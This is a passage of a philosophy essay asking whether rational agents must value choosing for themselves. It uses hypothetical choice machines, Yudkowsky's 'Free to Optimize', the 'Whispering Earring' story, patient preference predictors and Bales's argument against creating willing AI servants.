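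Enoch (2006) replied in *Agency, shmagency* on behalf of an imaginary sceptic. Suppose nobody counts as an agent without aiming at self-constitution. The sceptic answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning something very like an agent but without that aim. Until we can give the sceptic a reason to be an agent, it is hard to see why the requirements of agency should matter. That reason can't come from the requirements themselves, just as the rules of chess can't give you a reason to take up chess.

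Ferrero thinks agency is unlike chess because you can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth your time, but you can't stop being an agent to consider whether agency is, since weighing reasons is something agents do. Someone who sincerely argues that they don't care about agency is already taking part in it. Silverstein (2015) accepts that people can escape agency, but argues that there is no standpoint outside it from which to ask what one should do. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

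Even if these replies to Enoch succeed, they don't give Otto a reason to keep making his own decisions. He isn't a shmagent, because he asks for reasons, compares the machine's record with his own, and clearly explains to his deputy why he is handing his decisions over to the machine. Ferrero allows that an agent can deliberately end their own agency, temporarily or for good. For example, someone who takes a sleeping pill does it for a reason and carries out the decision, and then isn't an agent again until morning.

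A gardening club can likewise vote to dissolve itself. Its members have to vote as members and follow the club's rules, but that doesn't mean they are wrong to think the club is no longer worth keeping.

People who use the choice machine may still be agents. Ferrero describes full agency as the capacity to shape what you do in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. If someone asked Ruth why she was working on the footbridge, she could say that the machine had assigned her to it, that it was always right about what she wanted, and that she could switch it off if she disagreed. That seems like a good reason. Zeke with his electrodes has much less claim to be an agent, so a constitutivist would have a better case against the priests than against the machine.

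Ferrero defends only the general strategy and doesn't claim to have shown which requirements come with being an agent. To rescue premise 5, someone would have to show that valuing choosing for its own sake is one of those requirements, and neither Gewirth's argument nor Korsgaard's seems to show this.

### Whether Otto is a free agent

The other way to save premise 5 is to exclude Otto from it. McKay's theory concerns free, rational agents, and Otto may not seem free, because he automatically does whatever he ranks highest. If he isn't free, we could say that the premise was always limited to agents who really choose.

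His predictability can't be what disqualifies him. Estrup points out that we can often predict what people will do if we know their preferences, yet they still do it willingly. Ruth's friends could have predicted that she would pick the footbridge. If anything, Estrup says, completely erratic behaviour is a sign of lunacy rather than free will.

Otto is also free in McKay's sense. He understands the offer and could turn it down, and nobody is forcing him to accept. He was also free during the years when he planned the routes himself, and his c was zero then too.

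Perhaps free agents must also be able to step back from their goals and change them. Estrup thinks people who are conscious of their preferences have to decide whether to go on living by them, and are responsible if they do. An agent that could never question its ranking would fail this test, and a defender of the premise might reasonably leave such agents out.

But Otto could pass it. During a week's holiday, he might consider whether he would like to be more attached to running things, remember that everyone dreaded his predecessor, who was very attached to it, and conclude that he is content as he is. He would then have questioned his goals, and his c would still be zero. Anyone who insists that he can't have reflected properly, because proper reflection would have made him value choosing, is assuming the conclusion.

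The same thing happens if we define a free agent partly as one who values making its own choices. Premise 5 is then true of every free agent, but only because the definition excludes any agent who doesn't value this. The premise's truth would not depend on Ruth's refusal or on the machine.

A defender therefore has to define a free agent without mentioning valuing choice, and then argue that every agent who fits the definition values choice anyway. We could reasonably define a free agent as one who can choose, or as one who can revise their goals, but Otto fits both definitions. Another definition might exclude him, but it would have to do so for a better reason than his willingness to hand over the routes.

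## The objection from mirrored preferences

Otto lets a machine plan his routes because it plans better ones than he does. Copying raises two other problems for the argument from refusing the machine. First, a machine might copy its user so closely that its decisions are already hers. She would then give up nothing by using it, so it is unclear what people are refusing when they refuse the machine. Second, an agent might copy all its preferences from someone else. It would then have no life of its own to run and no reason to care who ran it, so it looks like another counterexample to premise 5, which makes a claim about every rational agent.

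### Predicting, improving and mirroring

If Ruth chose for herself in a restaurant, she would read the menu twice, remember a holiday in Brittany when she was nine, and order the sole. A choice machine could order for her in at least three ways.

A predicting machine orders what Ruth would have ordered, by whatever method it predicts this. It may only have counted that she ordered the sole on 38 of the last 40 evenings when it was on the menu. An improving machine orders whatever best suits her preferences, which tonight is the turbot, because the sole has been in the fridge since Tuesday. A mirror machine goes through Ruth's own reasoning, so it reads the menu twice, remembers Brittany and orders the sole.

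| Machine | Its order | What settles the order | When Ruth would make a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Sole | Evidence about what she would do | It makes the same mistake |
| Improving | Turbot | Her preferences and the facts | It avoids the mistake |
| Mirror | Sole | Her own reasoning, run elsewhere | It makes the same mistake for the same reasons |

All three machines satisfy S(machine) ≥ S(own), but only the improving machine can do strictly better. Ruth's machine so far has been the improving kind, at least on the day it made her speak up about the drainage.

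With an improving machine, Ruth's judgement makes no difference whenever it would have led her astray. A predicting machine always gives her what she would have chosen, but her reasons needn't play any part. If it only counts evenings, her memory of Brittany has nothing to do with why the sole arrives. With a mirror machine, that memory is again part of why it arrives. Ruth only misses doing the remembering and deciding herself, because she was talking to her brother at the time.

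The predicting machine and the mirror machine bring her the same plate of fish. If she refused the predicting machine but accepted the mirror machine, she would seem to want her decisions to come from her own reasons, wherever the reasoning happens. If she refused both, she would seem to want to do the reasoning herself.

Accepting the mirror machine wouldn't show that she didn't value choosing, though. She might accept it because she thinks its choices are her own, which is a tempting thought when the decision is large. Suppose Ruth would have spent a week torn between the footbridge and the car park. A mirror machine could run through that week in a second and then give her the memories, along with any change of heart she would have had. That seems more like Ruth thinking very fast than like a machine choosing for her. If the machine keeps the memories, it is more like a twin sister who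 agrees with Ruth about everything but whose choices are still not Ruth's.

### Whether the future still depends on your decisions

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a different way to tell whether a helper has taken over. He describes living by your own strength as steering your future towards what you prefer, with some understanding of how your actions affect it. Human helpers leave you plenty to steer, but a much more intelligent helper might not. He warns that people might stop trying because they trust the help, as some heirs to large trust funds do, or that the help might be so thorough that what people get no longer depends on what they choose.

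His example of the second danger involves money. A very powerful AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it hands you $250 and goes away. You then earn the $999,750 it predicted. The question is how much of this you did yourself.

Yudkowsky presents an argument between two views, which we can call the counting view and the dependence view. On the counting view, you made 99.975% of the money. On the dependence view, you had no influence on the outcome, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million.

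Defenders of the counting view reply that the AI has already left, so if you stopped working now, you would have only $250. Defenders of the dependence view appeal to Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would decline a smaller prize. People who decline the smaller prize treat the prediction as depending on the decision they are now making. By the same reasoning, if you decided not to work, the AI would have made a different forecast and given you a much larger gift.

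The dependence view implies that an AI that gave you a flat $1,000,000 would interfere less than one that gave you $250. This is surprising because the $1,000,000 would help you far more.

| What the AI aims at | Your total if you would earn $999,750 | Your total if you would earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You have at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You receive a gift of $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
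| You have exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

If you would earn $999,750, the AI with the flat gift and the AI with the exact target both give you $1,000,000, but your work adds to your total only with the flat gift. This is alarming on the counting view, since it means caring about how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did. A commenter on the essay put it more simply, suggesting that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less.

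If Ruth had been going to order lamb for dinner, the predicting machine and the mirror machine would both have ordered lamb. The improving machine would still have ordered the turbot. It responds to her preferences, but her decisions make no difference to what it orders, which gives her a reason to refuse it that doesn't apply to the other two.

The trouble is that a result can depend on what you would choose without your choosing anything. Imagine a country where the pollsters are never wrong. The government cancels the election, asks the pollsters who would have won, and swears her in. The result depends on how people would have voted as closely as any election result depends on how they do vote. But nobody has voted, and plenty of people would object. (Some of them would be worrying about the next government's pollsters.)

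It also seems possible to choose something you would have ended up with anyway. Philosophers who write about free will discuss cases in which someone stands ready to make you pick an option but never has to, because you pick it unprompted. You seem to have made that choice yourself. But if Ruth won a design competition and then learned that her uncle had rigged it so that she would have won with a blank sheet of paper, she would feel cheated, even if her bridge was the best entry. So whether the outcome depends on what you do seems to matter a good deal for achievements, but that dependence isn't the same thing as choosing.

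Yudkowsky accepts that it doesn't always matter who achieves a goal. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI found the cure. Otto feels the same way about vaccinations. Yudkowsky thinks running your own life is different, because there "we do care about the journey as well as the destination", and an AI that helps us should respect that. He defends this as what people in fact want, not as what reason requires.

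He also suggests a kind of help that would leave people in charge. Gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, so nobody prays to it to spare their aeroplane, but people can learn how it works and use it. A helper could improve the general rules of the world, keep them stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave people alone. Ruth's own decisions would then turn out better on average, but she would still make mistakes that an improving machine would have prevented.

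### The earring and the jewel

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an improving machine that goes much further than Ruth's. He posted the story, usually known as "The Whispering Earring", under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012).

The earring first tells each new wearer that they would be better off taking it out. If they ignore this warning, it never repeats it. From then on, its advice is always better than anything the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible. It starts with major decisions, moves on to small ones such as what to eat for breakfast, and ends by dictating the movements of individual muscles. None of its 274 recorded wearers regretted following it, and most became rich and much loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial noticed that the neocortex had wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes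 had grown. A sage talks to the earring for two hours, then has it locked in the deepest part of the treasure vaults.

One reader commented that it didn't matter who was living such a good life, as long as someone was. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, take over their goals, and go on living the same life, only better.

Another reader objected that the shrunken brain made the earring too easy to reject, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. They make swindlers recognizable and salad delicious. The wearer sets their strength with a knob and still makes every decision. The glasses should satisfy someone who only wants to do the choosing, but perhaps not someone who wants to know why they are choosing salad.

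*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* (2026) defends the earring. Its main argument begins with the wearers' ruined brains. They go on pursuing their goals and loving their families without the brain tissue this normally requires. Unless the story is careless about anatomy, the earring must be storing and running whatever the neocortex used to. The essay compares this to a mind upload, which moves a person's mind onto different hardware. If what matters in survival is psychological continuity, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, the wearer may have survived. The essay also suggests a kinder explanation of the earring's first piece of advice. Many people would regard the process as death, so it is only fair to warn them.

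The essay compares the earring to a device in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me". Everyone in the story has a jewel in their head that learns to mirror their brain's activity. Eventually surgeons throw away the brain and leave the jewel in control of the body, and this usually goes well.

A commenter in *sadly the whispering earring*, an earlier online discussion, had already objected to this comparison, arguing that the jewel does what the brain would have done, whereas the earring does something better and therefore different. So even a perfect defence of a mirror machine like the jewel wouldn't cover an improver like the earring.

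The essay answers that a more capable and less weak-willed version of you is still you. Its author takes stimulants for ADHD and sees them as helping with what the author already wanted to do. This is a fair point about some improvements. If a machine only got Ruth to finish her tax return on the day she meant to, she could hardly complain that it had replaced her. But someone who takes a stimulant still has to decide what to do with the afternoon, whereas the earring makes that decision for its wearer.

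Another commenter in the same discussion worried that the earring might not keep its wearer in character. It advises whatever will make the wearer happiest, so it will preserve their personality only as long as that makes them happy. By the time it controls their muscles, they might not notice if it stopped doing so. Ruth's machine is safer in this respect because it follows her preferences, and she would presumably prefer to stay recognisably herself. But nobody has a preference about every quirk. A mirror machine would keep her habit of humming while she fries fish, but an improving machine might end it if the humming made her slightly more likely to burn the fish.

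One reader replied to the essay that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of Stockfish, a chess engine, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. Whether that is a loss depends on why he plays. If he only wants the prize money, he should copy the engine, as long as he can do it without being caught.

The example becomes more useful if we replace Stockfish with a mirror machine that reproduces Carlsen's own thinking. He would then win exactly as many games as he does now. But if he received the machine's moves through an earpiece and played them, an arbiter who found the earpiece would disqualify him, even though he would have made every one of those moves himself. Carlsen would not be playing chess, even though his copy might be playing it brilliantly.

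Egan's jewel is a harder case because the brain is gone. If the jewel is the same person, that person is still choosing, and nobody else is left to miss out. Ruth, however, is sitting awake in the restaurant while her mirror machine reads the menu. She and the machine are doing different things, so there are two of them, whatever we say about a case where only one remained. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a mirror machine takes nothing away. Ruth loses something small, being the one who chooses, and a person might or might not care about that.

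### Predicting for patients who cannot choose

A machine that predicts preferences would already be useful to doctors. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband disagrees with her parents about what she would have wanted.

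In many legal systems, relatives in this position are supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that this standard combines a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, relatives' guesses about the patient's preference are only slightly more accurate than chance.

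Annette Rid, David Wendler and others therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then use the correlations to predict what a particular patient would choose. This is a plain predicting machine, and it relies on other people's answers rather than the patient's own past choices.

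Some critics think that predicting a patient's preference from traits she shares with other people fails to respect her autonomy, because it treats her preference as a product of the groups she belongs to. Defenders reply that a trait can be good evidence of a preference without being its cause or anyone's reason for it. If boat owners are more likely to refuse a ventilator, then a patient's owning a boat is evidence about what she wants, and using that evidence doesn't imply that the boat made her want it.

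Other critics object that an algorithm can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a husband knows from a recent conversation that his wife would refuse a certain treatment, but doesn't know why, doctors who follow his report don't seem to be disrespecting her.

*The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (Mainz 2022) raises a more serious difficulty. Patients may care how others work out what they want. In Mainz's example, Adam hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother correctly believes that he wouldn't want life support, and the rest of the family wrongly believe that he would. If doctors respect his wish to exclude her, they will give him treatment he doesn't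 want.

An accurate predictor would solve Adam's problem, since it would get the answer right without anyone asking his mother. It fails only with patients who object to the predictor itself, about 15% of patients in one survey that Mainz cites. We could try to predict who they are, but the best way might be to use the predictor, and they might object to that too, and so on. The same regress could arise for every method of guessing what patients want, including asking their families. Ruth's machine faces a similar problem if she wants to decide for herself which decisions are hers.

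Most patients seem less particular. Many say they want their family to decide, but according to Earp and colleagues, only 21.8% still prioritized this after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. So most of these patients probably valued their family's involvement mainly as a way to get the right treatment. That fits the suspicion that people often stick with a way of deciding because they think it works.

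Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in response to the complaint about group statistics. Developers would further train a large language model, an AI system that produces text, on a patient's own emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors could then query the resulting "digital psychological twin". It might predict that the young woman with the feeding tube would want to continue, unlike most women of her age and background. It would also estimate how strong her preferences were and how she wanted others to decide for her.

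Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the many critics of this plan and report some progress. Another team has built a similar prototype with different methods. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%, which is at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. Other researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each of them. The simulations' answers to a survey agreed with the real people's answers about 85% as well as those people agreed with themselves two weeks later. (This is less impressive than being right 85% of the time. If someone repeats 80% of their own answers, a simulation at that level would match about 68%.)

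*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues against personalised predictors and proposes a different AI system. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) stresses that even a prediction from a patient's own data is an inference, not a preference that she has thought about and authorised others to act on.

The personalised predictor is also partly an improving machine. Suppose a patient needs a drip but would have refused it because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues think the system should recommend the drip, because it should find the treatment that fits her deeper values rather than the decision she would really have made. McKay, who gives priority to people's actual choices over idealised ones, would presumably object. The improvement may be justified, but it means that accurate prediction is no longer the goal, and a patient who agreed to a digital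 twin might be surprised that it recommends a treatment she would have refused.

None of this takes a choice away from anyone, because the patients can't choose. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, observes that neither prediction nor asking a relative supports autonomy in the sense of sovereignty. Prediction may help with authenticity, the fit between decisions and the patient's own preferences, which is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation. So someone could consistently welcome the predictor for use in a coma and refuse Ruth's machine.

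Conscious patients are closer to Ruth's situation. A surgeon who knows what a patient would say still has to ask her, because her answer gives permission as well as information. The rule is also a practical safeguard, since surgeons who didn't have to ask would sometimes predict whatever suited them. But it would seem odd to drop the rule for a surgeon who never guessed wrong, which suggests that people value being asked as more than a safeguard.

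### An agent with someone else's preferences

Nell, like Otto, is hypothetical. She is Ruth's assistant and a preference-mirroring agent, meaning that she copies another person's preferences and has no other ends of her own. If Ruth wants the footbridge project, Nell wants Ruth to have it, and if Ruth changes her mind, Nell soon does too. In the notation of decision theory, U(Nell, x) = U(Ruth, x) for every outcome x.

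Suppose someone offers Nell a choice machine that would decide her hours, her flat and her lunch. She asks whether this would make any difference to Ruth. If it wouldn't, she doesn't mind either way, and if it would free her to be more useful, she accepts. She sees no loss in having a machine choose for her, because her own choices were only a way of getting Ruth what Ruth wanted.

But Nell isn't indifferent to all choosing, because she copies Ruth's wish to choose along with everything else. When Ruth would rather pick her own job than let the machine pick a better one, Nell wants her to turn the machine down. She wants this for its own sake, in the same sense that Ruth does, but she wants Ruth to be the one who chooses. If Nell had copied the wish word for word, as "I want to pick my own job", she would want to pick Nell's job, and she would then have a goal that Ruth didn't give her.

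Nell is also as consistent as Ruth, because they have the same preferences. If Ruth's are complete and transitive, so are Nell's. (If Ruth can't rank engineering against the boatyard, Nell can't either, and Nell would need something of her own to choose between them.) So if premise 5 says that every rational agent values making its own choices, Nell is a counterexample, just as Otto is.

The premise fails even if it was meant only for agents with ends of their own, because Otto has an end of his own and still puts no value on choosing. A defender might restrict the premise this way to exclude Nell, on the grounds that she is really a part of Ruth. This has some force, because when we ask whether Nell minds losing control of her life, we assume that some things in it matter to her apart from Ruth.

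A more modest claim might still be true, namely that you can't value your own choices for their own sake unless you have ends of your own. On one reading, this is trivially true, because wanting to choose is already an end of your own if nobody else gave you that want. On another reading, you need other ends besides that one, which is more interesting but probably false. A small child may insist on choosing between two identical cups, and howl if her father hands her one, although she has no preference between them. She seems to care about choosing and, for the moment, not about anything the choice would get her.

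Few adults are like that about most things. Ruth wants to choose Tom's present partly because she cares about Tom, and she wants to choose her career partly because she has ideas about what is worth building. Without those attachments, her wish to choose would look much more like the child's wish for a cup. So the example of Nell helps explain why choosing matters to people like Ruth, even though having ends of one's own isn't enough to make choosing matter to everyone.

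### What a willing servant lacks

Nell doesn't think she is missing anything, but she could be wrong. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AI systems very like her. They are happy, free to leave, and have never wanted anything except to serve. He assumes that they matter morally and are about as sophisticated as humans. Petersen (2007) had argued in *The ethics of robot servitude* that it could be permissible to design robots that want to serve human ends. Bales thinks creating such servants would impair their autonomy, which gives us a strong but not decisive reason not to do it.

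Bales argues that the servants' desires are derivative. They want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Someone who has to check what another person wants before wanting anything hardly seems self-governing. Like Garnett, Bales uses the example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything, but he points out that even she must have some wishes of her own, whereas the servants have none. He also thinks they lack self-respect, because they fail to respond to the value of their own agency, and the relationship goes only one way. Ruth's wants shape Nell's whole life, but Ruth, who spends her day thinking about bridges, does not shape her own life around Nell.

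Bales also thinks it matters how the servants got their desires. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so he needs to explain why being designed to serve is worse than being brought up by parents. One explanation, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, is that the servants could never get rid of their desire to serve, since they have no other desires that would lead them to question it. Bales prefers to say that giving someone a desire is illegitimate when it disrespects their agency, as it does when you create a person in order to direct all their desires toward satisfying yours.

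One objection is that people breed labradors to enjoy fetching things, which seems harmless. Bales replies that labradors have plenty of other interests, and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough. A harder objection is that creating a happy servant doesn't make it worse off, since otherwise it wouldn't exist. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is out of the room. He also mentions a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is worth living. He admits that he may be wrongly treating AI systems as if they were human, and that autonomy might not matter for beings with a different psychology.

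If Bales is right, choice or something close to it is valuable even for agents who don't value it. That supports the claim that choice is valuable, but not premise 5, since he says the servants may not resent their position. A defender could try to use his point about self-respect to criticize Nell's rationality, arguing that she overlooks the real value of her own agency. But the defender would need an independent argument that her agency has this value, and inferring it from Ruth's refusal would assume that what holds for Ruth also holds for Nell. Even with such an argument, Nell, like Otto, might value her capacity to choose without wanting to use it.

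Bales's argument also applies to the choice machine, which has no ends beyond Ruth's. If the machine mattered morally, it would be a willing servant, and Ruth could justifiably refuse to use it for its sake rather than her own. The thought experiment must therefore also stipulate that the machine does not matter morally.

This is easy to accept for a machine that counts how often Ruth has ordered sole, but harder for a mirror machine, which has to remember Brittany, worry about the car park and come round to the footbridge on Wednesday. A machine that reproduced all of Ruth's reasoning would presumably also reproduce her wish to make her own decisions. If that copy were conscious, it wouldn't be a willing servant like Nell, because it would be someone very like Ruth who spent her days choosing another woman's dinner when she would rather be having dinner with her brother.
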